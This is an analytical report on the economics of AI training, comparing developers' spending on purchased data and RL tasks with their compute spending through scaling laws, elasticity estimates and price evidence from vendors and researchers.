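The following example is this report's own and uses the corrected constants. It assumes a training run of 10^26 operations at $1 per 10^18 operations, so compute costs $100 million. A developer would pay that rate if it rented a chip for $2 an hour and got 2 × 10^18 useful operations from it each hour.

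| Price per million tokens | Tokens bought | Data spending | Data-to-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 16.4 trillion | $0 | 0 |
| $1 | 13.7 trillion | $14 million | 0.14 |
| $16 | 6.2 trillion | $100 million | 1 |
| $64 | 3.3 trillion | $213 million | 2.1 |

Data spending matches compute spending at about $16 per million tokens. At that price, the developer buys 62% fewer tokens than it would use if data were free, and trains a model with 2.7 trillion parameters instead of 1 trillion. The predicted loss rises only from 1.880 to 1.884. Most of that loss would remain with any model, but the rest rises by only 6%.

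The $16 price at which the two bills match depends heavily on the size of the run and on how often the developer uses the data. With a hundred times as much compute and the same token price, the ratio would be 0.19, for the reason given above. If the same tokens served ten runs of the original size, the developer would pay for the data once and for the computing ten times, and the matching price would rise to about $160. Some reuse is likely, since final runs account for only about a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute at the companies Denain and Wu examined, although many experiments need only a small part of a dataset.

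Text written to order costs far more than any of these prices. Kandpal and Raffel assumed that people write 30 words a minute, without pausing to think, for $3.85 an hour. That comes to about $2,100 per million words, or $1,600 per million tokens if three words make four tokens. At that price, the formula puts data spending at almost ten times compute spending, but for a model with 28 trillion parameters trained on 0.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.02 tokens per parameter. The formula is not reliable at that ratio, since Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some of them had losses up to 70% higher than comparable runs.

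### How far newer laws change the answer

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, explain why the older law fails at such extremes. It adds the two penalties together, which means that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the sum implies. They raise the combined penalty to a power:

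L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their own set of training runs, this reduced the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%.

Raising the whole penalty to a power does not change which combination of *N* and *D* makes it smallest, so the formula for S/K still holds, but with different constants. Videau and colleagues fitted their law to two collections of runs. In the example above, data and compute spending match at a price of about $12 per million tokens using the constants from one collection, and about $4 using those from the other. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give $8. As compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter rises in one of the two newer fits and falls in the other. All of these fits come from runs thousands of times smaller than the one in the example, so the price could easily be wrong by more than this range suggests.

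A bigger weakness is that these laws assume the developer uses each token once. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, count the distinct examples in a dataset separately from the total the model sees, including repeats. Their law has a third penalty, for overfitting, which means memorising a small dataset and doing worse on new cases. A developer can then respond to expensive data by making more passes over less of it. Kandpal and Raffel had called for "price-optimal" models of this kind, which divide a sum of money between data and training.

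Bryant and Liu work through an example with a fixed budget equivalent to about 10^22 operations. They express the price of data relative to compute, so the dollar prices below use the same rate of $1 per 10^18 operations.

| Kind of data | Price per million tokens | Passes over the data | Data's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | 0% |
| Web text | $0.01 | 2.7 | 12% |
| Licensed collections | $1 | 80 | 63% |
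| Expert or simulated data | $10 | 1,250 | 86% |

At $1 per million tokens, data accounts for 63% of this budget but only 12% of the total in the earlier example, mainly because this run is about ten thousand times smaller and data makes up a larger share of spending in small runs. Repeating data lowers its share, which would be about 80% of the same budget under the single-pass formula.

The strength of that effect is uncertain because Bryant and Liu chose the constants for the overfitting penalty to illustrate the method, rather than measuring them on large language models. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which four passes over the same text did little harm, but that is far fewer than 80 passes or 1,250.

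All these laws also predict loss on text similar to the training text. If a developer bought records of how accountants deal with unusual cases, average loss might hardly change even if the model became useful to accountants. DePue's case for buying data depends largely on gaps of this kind, so a low break-even price for general text neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

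Much of the data that developers now buy is for RL, where a model makes many attempts at each purchased problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute *C* increases:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

*R* is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and R_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on mathematics problems and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. The best method they tested had an estimated ceiling of 61%.

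The model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems, so the ceiling is what compute can achieve without new data. Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by changing the training method or using a larger model, and they did not measure how much new problems would raise it, so the ceiling does not by itself show that developers need to buy more problems. Developers may also rarely reach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve flattens only late in training, beyond most runs with limited compute, and that a law without a ceiling fits the earlier part equally well. Both laws predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

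Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, did vary the number of problems. They found that the best number of attempts per problem in each round of training rises with the compute budget, then levels off. Performance kept improving up to 512 attempts with 6,000 problems, but only up to 256 with 500 problems, where 512 led to overfitting. A larger set of problems therefore lets a developer use more compute productively, although twelve times as many problems only doubled the useful number of attempts. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, bases its case for expensive training tasks on a similar complementarity between tasks and compute.

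However, reusing problems can substitute for buying many new ones. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct mathematics problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times caused overfitting. In that setting, a developer could have bought one twenty-fifth as many problems and obtained a model that was about as good.

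This saving applied only within mathematics. The same training barely improved the models at programming or science questions, and it made the larger ones worse at logic puzzles. A developer can repeat mathematics problems instead of buying more of them, but this cannot replace problems in accounting or law. Compute is therefore a better substitute for more examples of a familiar kind than for data from a new field.

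### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If data becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the best amount of data to use per unit of compute falls by σ percent. Models often treat σ as constant, because spending then follows a simple rule:

S/K = m × (p/c)^(1−σ)

Here *p*/*c* is the price of data relative to compute, and *m* is a constant that depends on the technology. When this relative price rises, the developer pays more for each unit of data but buys fewer units, and σ determines which effect is larger. The table shows what happens if *p*/*c* quadruples.

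| σ | Data used per unit of compute | Data-to-compute spending ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Quadruples |
| 0.5 | Halves | Doubles |
| 1 | Falls to a quarter | Unchanged |
| 2 | Falls to a sixteenth | Falls to a quarter |

If the elasticity of substitution between data and compute is below one, the two are complements, and an increase in the relative price of data raises its share of spending; if it is above one, they are substitutes, and the same increase lowers that share. Data can become relatively more expensive even if experts charge the same, because chips get cheaper. Forecasters who agree about future prices could still disagree about whether data's share will rise or fall if they disagree about the elasticity.

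DePue's inference would be correct if σ were exactly one and equal importance meant that *m* equals one, because spending on data and compute would then be equal at any price. For any other value of σ, spending on the two can be equal at only one relative price.

The pretraining laws point to a value below one. In the single-pass law, σ changes with the spending ratio *s* = S/K:

σ = s/((1 + α)s + α + β)

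With the corrected constants, σ is close to zero when data is nearly free, 0.49 when data and compute spending are equal, and never more than 0.74. This is why raising the token price from $16 to $64 in the earlier example roughly doubled the ratio. Bryant and Liu's example allows repetition but behaves in much the same way. The ratio between any two of their paid categories changes as it would if σ were about 0.45. These values follow from the shape of the formulas, and Bryant and Liu's also depends on constants they chose for illustration, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

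If σ is about 0.5, scarcer data would take a larger share of spending, as DePue expects. But a method that doubled what a model learns from each token would in effect halve the price of data and lower the ratio of data spending to compute spending by about 30%. Experiments on such methods therefore matter a good deal to the forecast.

### Essential inputs can be cheap

Suppose a baker needs 2 cents' worth of yeast and 50 cents' worth of flour to make an ordinary loaf. The baker cannot make the loaf without both, but spends 25 times as much on flour. If the price of yeast quadrupled, the baker would still need the same amount and would spend 8 cents on it. A baker who could keep a sourdough starter, which takes only flour, water and time, might stop buying yeast. Both bakers need something to make the dough rise, but we cannot infer from that alone how much they spend on yeast or how they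 respond to its price.

Spending on an input depends on how much a little more of it would improve the model. When a developer has divided its budget as well as possible, the ratio of data spending to compute spending equals the improvement from 1% more data divided by the improvement from 1% more compute. Free web text is an extreme case. If its compute is fixed, a developer at the Chinchilla optimum gains nothing from another 1% of free tokens, because it would have to shrink the model to train on them.

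Forecasting that data and compute spending will be equal in 2030 therefore means predicting that, by then, 1% more data will improve models as much as 1% more compute.

The history of computing gives reason not to assume that σ stays constant. In an essay on whether more efficient training reduces demand for chips, Epoch AI notes that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of the US economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, as it would for a good that readily replaces others. After 2000, computing kept getting cheaper but its share fell, to about 0.6% in early 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI attributes the decline to saturation of the earlier uses. A forecast based on a σ estimated from pre-2000 data would have wrongly predicted that the share would keep rising.

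### What evidence would reveal σ

The most direct test would be to train many models with different amounts of purchased data and compute, and look for combinations that reach the same score. If halving the number of tasks required only 10% more compute, replacing data would be cheap at that point, but if it required ten times as much compute, replacing data would be very expensive. Researchers could then estimate σ from how quickly that trade-off worsens as data becomes scarcer. Tan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each did part of this, for mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The same experiment on office work or medicine would be closer to what developers now pay for.

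Researchers could also estimate σ from developers' purchases if developers published prices as well as spending. Suppose the price of data relative to compute doubled and the ratio of data spending to compute spending rose by 41%. Since 2^(1 − σ) would then be 1.41, σ would be about 0.5. Mercor's revenue growth is not enough for this calculation, because revenue alone does not show how much of the increase came from higher prices. Developers also took up large-scale RL during the same period, which made expert data more valuable at any given price. A sudden change in price alone would be more informative, such as one caused by a court ruling that made developers pay for text they had been taking for free, or by export controls that made chips more expensive for only some developers.

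*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) also recommends combining controlled experiments, natural experiments and evidence on companies' investment decisions. The ideal source would be a record of each company's training datasets, model performance and revenue, but no such record is public.

Even with company figures, the answer might depend on how the inputs are measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for a related pair of inputs, research compute and researchers' labour, from how AI companies' use of each changed with wages and the price of compute. Using raw compute, it found a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When it measured compute by the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, σ was −0.10, effectively zero, which makes them complements. Data would be even harder to measure, because a token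 of web text, a licensed article and a graded legal task have no natural common unit.

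## What a training task costs and how much compute it uses

In RL, a single task is a natural unit for comparing spending on data and compute. A developer pays for the task once, as data, and for compute every time a model attempts it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that the compute used on one task would soon cost about $2,400, and concluded that developers should pay a few thousand dollars for the task itself. They wrote the post for Mechanize, which builds and sells such tasks and would profit if developers agreed.

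### The Mechanize calculation

The calculation starts with the number of tokens in one attempt at a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from real software bugs, a transcript of one attempt averaged about 20,000 tokens. Erdil and colleagues had seen about 100,000 on newer training tasks. They expected half a million within a year, because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing fivefold a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model.

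Erdil and colleagues assumed that the model would attempt each task 64 times, a number they attribute to the training of DeepSeek's R1. One training run then costs:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task

Developers reuse the same task in experiments and in later models. Five uses bring the total to $2,400. With the 100,000-token transcripts of 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five uses. The post therefore also argues that paying much less than $500 per task was already inefficient.

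Predicting a task's price from its compute cost assumes that data and compute are complements. If a developer is going to spend $2,400 training on a task, buying a poor one for $100 saves little and may waste the compute. Erdil and colleagues therefore predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. They expected data and compute spending per task to rise proportionally after that, and developers to move away from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors.

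The cost of the compute used on a task does not determine the task's price. If a $100 task wastes half of its $2,400 of compute, it makes sense to pay up to $1,200 more for a task that wastes none. If a $500 task wastes only 5% of the same compute, a perfect one saves just $120. A better task could still be worth thousands of dollars if it teaches a skill that no cheaper task can, but its price then depends on the value of the skill. Working out how much to pay requires knowing how fast quality improves with price, which Erdil and colleagues do not measure.

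### Testing the inputs

Grok 4's price shows what xAI could have earned by selling the same computing time to customers. That cost is sensible for deciding whether a task is worth training on, as long as customers are waiting to buy the time. It is too high for comparing data spending with compute spending, because it includes xAI's markup. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, thinks the markup could easily be threefold, which would cut the $480 to $160.

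Charging the output price for a whole transcript can also make the estimate too high or too low. It can be too high because some of the transcript is text that the model only read, such as files and error messages, and reading a token costs less than writing one. It can be too low because the model reads much of this text many times. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified with software that sent the model the entire history of the attempt at every step. This input accounted for most of the cost, even after discounts for repeated text.

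The tokens an agent reads can cost far more than the tokens it writes. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match results published in the Nature family of journals. Claude Opus 4.7 read 24 million tokens per attempt and wrote about 179,000, and an attempt cost $21.65 at list prices. At $15 per million, the written tokens alone would have cost $2.69, about an eighth of the total.

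Half a million tokens is plausible for a hard task in 2026. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts attempts at more than a million output tokens for the hardest tasks that a leading model can solve half the time. Many training tasks are much smaller, though. The compute a task uses also depends partly on which model attempts it. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same problems.

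Falling prices partly offset the cost of longer attempts. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. That would offset fivefold growth in transcript length if a developer kept training models of the same ability, but frontier developers train better models each year, so they get only part of the saving.

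The number of attempts is less uncertain, since people in the industry commonly mention 64, 100 or 128. R1 cost far less to train than one might expect from the calculation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version and 80 hours to train the final one. At $2 per chip-hour, all the RL cost about $285,000. That sum would cover fewer than 600 tasks at $480 each.

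The number of times a developer uses each task is the hardest input to check. Kourabi and Patel write that developers buy a simulated website once and reuse it for future models. But a task stops being useful when models find it easy, and andersonbcdefg argues in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that an environment's value falls towards zero once models have the skill it teaches. Until then, a developer might use a task in dozens of experiments, and Tan and colleagues found that repeating a mathematics problem 25 times did no significant harm.

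The table shows how much these choices matter. The $5 price removes a threefold markup from Grok 4's.

| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Compute per run | Uses | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens at $5 per million | $0.50 | 64 | $32 | 2 | $64 |
| 500,000 tokens at $5 per million | $2.50 | 64 | $160 | 5 | $800 |
| Mechanize | $7.50 | 64 | $480 | 5 | $2,400 |
| *NatureBench* attempt at list price | $21.65 | 64 | $1,386 | 5 | $6,928 |
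| 1 million tokens at $15 per million | $15 | 128 | $1,920 | 5 | $9,600 |

The highest total is 150 times the lowest, and one actual training run falls near the middle of that range. In a Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody, described training GLM 4.7, an openly available Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute. That is about $280 per task for one run, or $1,400 per task over five such runs. The training raised the model's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%.

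### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had reached a similar idea before he read the Mechanize post, while arguing that better environments would sustain the existing pace of AI progress without speeding it up. He thought it could be reasonable for developers to spend about as much on an environment, to within a factor of ten, as on the compute for training on it. He estimated that compute at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each.

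When a commenter pointed him to Mechanize's calculation, Greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought it overstated average spending within a year "by maybe 10x or more". The commenter noticed that both estimates assumed a similar number of attempts, since five uses of 64 attempts each make 320. The estimates differed because Mechanize put the cost of each attempt at $7.50, while Greenblatt put it at no more than $1. The commenter added that hard software tasks often use millions of tokens.

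Greenblatt replied that developers would also train on many smaller tasks, and that compute costs developers less than the listed price. He accepted that looking only at the hardest software tasks would close a fair part of the gap between the two estimates. He also expected total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because an industry already exists to supply more compute, while nobody can quickly expand production of good environments. He found it plausible that developers would pay Mechanize's prices for some excellent environments, but not for the typical one.

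A reader of the same post on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's compute estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The reader assumed 100 rounds of training with about 100 attempts in each. That total of 10,000 attempts seems high for one task but reasonable for an environment that contains a hundred tasks. People in the industry use "environment" for both a single task and a set of tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement about prices.

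### What developers pay

The best survey of prices is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain published through Epoch AI in early 2026. They interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer AI labs and frontier developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. Four more people only checked the findings. The interviewees are anonymous and did not supply contracts, so the prices are what they remember or have heard.

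| Item | Price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |

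An expensive environment can still have a low cost per task, because its cost is spread across all the tasks it supports. A copy of an office application may support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 copy with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100. Coding environments more often contain a single task, but they are cheaper to set up.

Exclusivity makes quoted prices harder to compare. A task that costs $2,000 with exclusive rights might cost $400 to $500 without them. If a vendor sells the non-exclusive version to five developers, its revenue and the industry's data spending stay about the same, but each developer pays only a fifth to a quarter as much. Mechanize's argument is about how much one developer spends on data relative to its own compute, so a price quoted without its exclusivity terms is weak evidence for or against it.

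Most of the prices in the study were below the few thousand dollars that Mechanize had predicted for later in 2026, but higher than Greenblatt's objections would suggest. Dividing Mechanize's $2,400 by three for the markup and by ten for the gap between environments and compute gives $80 per task. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as context for their prices, but they took it from Mechanize, so it is not an independent estimate.

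Barber and Denain concluded that compute spending "will still dwarf RL environment spending". The Information had reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compared this with a projected $19 billion of R&D compute at OpenAI in 2026, while allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion, that would be about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates it spent on developing models in 2025. The gap between environment and compute spending was probably wider than this suggests, because most of the year in question fell in 2026, when Anthropic's compute spending was growing quickly. By mid-2026, frontier developers were "budgeting billions" for environments, according to Zhan, an investor, in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at a machine-learning conference.

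### Whether the prediction came true

Mechanize's year ended in August 2026. In his talk that summer, Foody said a customer might offer, for example, $2,000 per legal task, and that Mercor's tasks ranged from $50 to $10,000. Some take a person a few hours and others up to a month. He said ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin.

Expert wages alone now put the cost of many tasks in the range that Mechanize predicted. In October 2026, PYMNTS reported advertised rates of up to $120 an hour for software engineers and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, in addition to the $400 for lawyers. Ten hours of work at these rates costs $1,200 to $4,000 before the vendor's margin.

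Mechanize's own tasks must cost more than that to produce. The company tells prospective employees that one engineer usually takes about a week to make a task and spends most of that time checking that the automatic grader is fair and hard to cheat. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer* offers a base salary of $350,000, or about $6,700 a week before bonuses and other costs. Mechanize must therefore charge more than $6,700 for a typical task, sell it to several customers, or lose money. It is a small producer, since even if all of its roughly 35 staff made a task every week, they would produce fewer than 2,000 a year.

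Mercor sells on a much larger scale and seems to charge less than $2,000 for most tasks. Foody said that certain frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would pay $100 million a month, but Mercor's revenue from all its customers averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of 2026. So either very few customers buy that many tasks for long, or they pay well under $2,000 for most of them.

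Developers also still use automatically generated tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They describe a similar automated process that took 450,000 proposed code changes, ran the tests for each, and kept 21,336 usable tasks. Each task made this way costs very little, which lowers the average price of the tasks a model trains on.

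The prediction therefore came true for tasks that experts write to order, which are now a large business. It probably did not come true for the average task, where Greenblatt's judgement looks more accurate. Prices may have risen between early and mid-2026, but we can't establish that by comparing Barber and Denain's range with one vendor's example.

### From one task to a whole budget

Even if developers paid as much for each task as for the compute used on it, their total budgets for data and compute could be far apart. For spending on purchased tasks:

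data-to-compute ratio = (price of a task ÷ compute cost of a task) × share of all compute used on purchased tasks

A developer that buys 50,000 tasks a month at $2,000 each spends $1.2 billion a year on them. If each task uses $2,400 of compute over its lifetime, the year's tasks use $1.44 billion of compute, which is close to what they cost to buy. But if the developer's R&D compute costs $19 billion that year, as projected for OpenAI in 2026, these tasks account for only about 8% of it, and the ratio of data spending to total R&D compute spending is 0.06. To spend $19 billion on tasks at the same price, the developer would have to buy 9.5 million a year, almost 16 times as many.

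The remaining compute is used for pretraining, experiments that need no purchased tasks, and RL with tasks that cost almost nothing. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if those developers spent as much on each task as on the compute used to train on it, their spending on tasks would be at most about 5% of their spending on pretraining. OpenAI has relied more on RL. For 18 months it used the same base model, GPT-4o, for its flagship models and improved them through post-training alone, so matching task spending to compute spending would affect its total budget more.

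Raising the ratio would also require vendors to produce far more tasks without lowering their quality. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a commentary addressed to data vendors, seanzcai argues that developers would already spend more if more good data were available. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them, and one founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks limited the company's revenue.

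## Estimates that data already costs more than training runs

Even at a few thousand dollars per task, a frontier developer's data spending would be well below its R&D compute spending. But two studies from 2025 found that data costs more than training. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared the revenue of data vendors with the cost of final training runs. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models. These results don't contradict the earlier estimates, because neither study compared what developers pay for data with the cost of all the compute they use for development.

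### Vendor revenue against final training runs

Kang, the computer scientist who told The Verge that developers were spending more than ever on human data, worked with Zhu to compare the costs of data and compute in 2024. For data, they added up the estimated revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the reported costs of training leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. They estimated that data cost 3.1 times as much as compute. They made the same estimates for 2023 and reported that data costs had grown 88-fold in a year, while compute costs had grown 1.3-fold.

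The factor of 88 cannot be the growth of the vendors' combined revenue. Scale reportedly earned $870 million in 2024, according to Zhu and Kang, and Surge earned about $1 billion. If combined revenue had grown 88-fold, all the vendors would have earned only about $21 million in 2023. But in early 2024 Scale was asking Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, which would be unlikely in an industry that small.

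Zhu and Kang say that Mercor largely drove the figure, and they do not expect such growth to continue. But Mercor's run rate at the end of 2024 was $34.6 million, less than 2% of the combined revenue, so it could hardly have affected the growth of the total. The 88 is more likely an average of the companies' growth rates, which gives Mercor the same weight as Scale. If one vendor grew from $500 million to $1 billion and another from $200,000 to $35 million, their average growth would be about 88-fold, but their combined revenue would only roughly double.

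The ratio of 3.1 is more informative, though it depends on which companies and models it includes. If Zhu and Kang used the press figures for Scale and Surge, vendor revenue came to roughly $1.9 billion, and the training runs must have cost about $600 million in total. If government contracts and AI applications made up half of Scale's business, removing them would lower the ratio to 2.4. Including spending on smaller vendors, licences and developers' own data teams would raise it again. Vendor revenue also includes whatever Google paid, although none of the models that Zhu and Kang name is Google's.

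Timing also affects the ratio, because developers spend money on a model months before they release it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each period's compute spending with the models released one quarter later. Zhu and Kang compared 2024 revenue with 2024 releases, which leaves out GPT-4.5. OpenAI released that model in February 2025, after a final training run that cost around $400 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Including it lowers the ratio from 3.1 to about 1.9.

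Counting only final training runs affects the ratio of data costs to compute costs the most. Zhu and Kang say in footnotes that they exclude capital expenditure and the research before a final run. If final runs are about a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI, counting all R&D compute lowers the ratio from 3.1 to about 0.3. The ratio would be higher using the larger shares at the other two companies Denain and Wu examined.

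| Company whose share is applied | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending | Data-to-compute ratio, R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 0.70 |

Data spending would equal R&D compute spending only if final runs took 32% of R&D compute spending, which is more than the central estimate for any of the three companies. OpenAI is the only one of the three whose models Zhu and Kang name, so the right share for the whole group they cover is unknown. It could be higher because, as Denain and Wu point out, a company behind the frontier can copy what already works and skip many experiments, which would leave more of its compute for final runs. MiniMax's share is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's is not.

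Zhu and Kang defend their narrow measure as the "marginal" cost of training, the extra cost of producing one more model. But vendor revenue includes data that developers bought for experiments, tests and models they never released, so it isn't a marginal cost in that sense. Developers can also reuse much of this year's data for their next model, while they have to pay for the next run's compute in full. The 3.1 figure therefore compares nearly everything developers paid data vendors in a year with only the compute cost of final training runs.

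### MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL

Zhu and Kang also examine two individual models. The Chinese developer MiniMax trained the first with RL on about 140,000 samples, using roughly $500,000 of compute. Zhu and Kang assume that human labelling would have cost $100 per sample, or $14 million in total, which is 28 times the cost of the compute. They add that even at $10 per sample, the data would cost about three times as much as the compute.

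MiniMax's own report, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), describes where the samples came from:

| Kind of problem | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | nearly 50,000 | Public collections and official competitions |
| Logic puzzles | about 53,000 | A program that generates and checks puzzles |
| Competitive programming | 30,000 | Public websites, with some tests written by a model |
| Software engineering | several thousand | Public code on GitHub |

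These add up to about 140,000, and MiniMax did not need to hire anyone to write them. Most of the work was selection, which took staff time and compute. For mathematics, the company started with hundreds of thousands of problems, had a strong model attempt each one ten times, and discarded those the model never or nearly always solved. MiniMax did use human annotators to test the model that graded another 25,000 general questions, but the report does not give the cost of their work.

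The $100 is therefore what each sample might have cost to commission, and MiniMax probably spent a small fraction of $14 million on data. At about $3.80 per sample, the data would have cost as much as the RL compute. Machine-made data can be far cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) generated preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, for one to two cents a pair. At two cents each, 140,000 samples would cost $2,800. A competition problem with a reliable answer is harder to produce than a preference pair, but $100 is 5,000 times two cents, and Zhu and Kang allow for only a tenfold error.

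The compute figure is also incomplete because it covers only the RL stage, for which MiniMax rented 512 chips for three weeks for $534,700. Before that stage, the company continued pretraining an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 45.9 billion parameters for each token, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2 × 10^24 operations. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about rental prices and chip efficiency, this pretraining would cost about $5 million, with a plausible range of $2.5 million to $12 million. Including it would reduce the ratio of data cost to compute cost from 28 to about 2.4, even at $100 per sample and without counting the original model's pretraining.

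The second model, described in *SkyRL-SQL* (Liu, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller, with 7 billion parameters. It turns questions in English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It sends trial queries to a database, reads the results and corrects its query before answering. Training on only 653 samples raised its accuracy by up to 9.2% on five tests. The model beat GPT-4o and a model of the same size that had trained on 2.5 million machine-made samples. Zhu and Kang put the cost of the data at $60,000 (600 samples at $100 each), which is 167 times the $360 they give for compute.

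That ratio reflects the size of the model more than the price of data. The $360 paid for a short stage of extra training on an existing model. If a developer used the same 600 samples to train a model a hundred times larger, compute might cost $36,000, and the ratio would fall below two. The length of each attempt also affects the ratio. RL compute cost 60 cents per sample for SkyRL-SQL and about $3.80 for MiniMax-M1, but about $280 per task when Mercor trained GLM 4.7 on professional work.

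Zhu and Kang's conclusion does hold in some cases where a developer specialises a finished model with tasks that experts wrote to order. In such cases, data can easily cost more than compute. At $2,000 per task, the price Foody gave as an example, Mercor's 1,800 tasks for GLM 4.7 would cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute.

Developers may also have good reason to pay people to check data that is free to copy. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* found errors in 52.8% of a widely used set of public SQL test questions. Training on expert-verified data raised an openly available model's accuracy to 88.55% on a corrected version of the test, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. The result supports Zhu and Kang's view that good human data is valuable, though it does not show how much the checking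 cost.

### The cost of writing the training text again

Like Zhu and Kang's $100, Kandpal and Raffel's estimate for pretraining text is a replacement cost. In a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they took 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, estimated how many words each had trained on, and calculated the wages of people who would write that many words. At their rates of 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the cost of a trillion words works out as follows:

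1 trillion words ÷ 1,800 words per hour = 556 million hours

556 million hours × $3.85 per hour = $2.1 billion

Writing a training set of 10 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest in 2024, would take about 278,000 people a year of full-time work. It would cost $16 billion, more than twice OpenAI's estimated bill for all its compute that year.

Data is usually estimated to cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4. It is far higher for DeepSeek-V3, at about 6,000, largely because DeepSeek reported such a low cost for its final training run. The ratio rises when a developer finds a cheaper way to train on the same text, so a trend in the ratio is poor evidence of a trend in the cost of data.

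The assumed wage and speed are deliberately low. At these rates a novel costs $150, and few people would write one for that amount. The vendor advertisement that attracted ifeng's writer offered at least $45 an hour, nearly twelve times the assumed wage, for work that required a lot of thought. Realistic rates would make the total many times larger.

Even with more realistic rates, the estimate would not be a forecast, because a developer that copies text pays its writers only if a law or a contract requires it. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge this when they call the labour behind training data a "seldom paid" expense. They argue in their title that data *should* be the most expensive part of a model. That is a claim about what developers owe writers, and someone could accept it and still expect developers to pay almost nothing.

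If developers had to pay this rate, they would also buy much less text, less than a twentieth as much in the earlier scaling-law example. Multiplying the rate by the amount of text they took for free therefore gives a bill that no developer would choose to pay.

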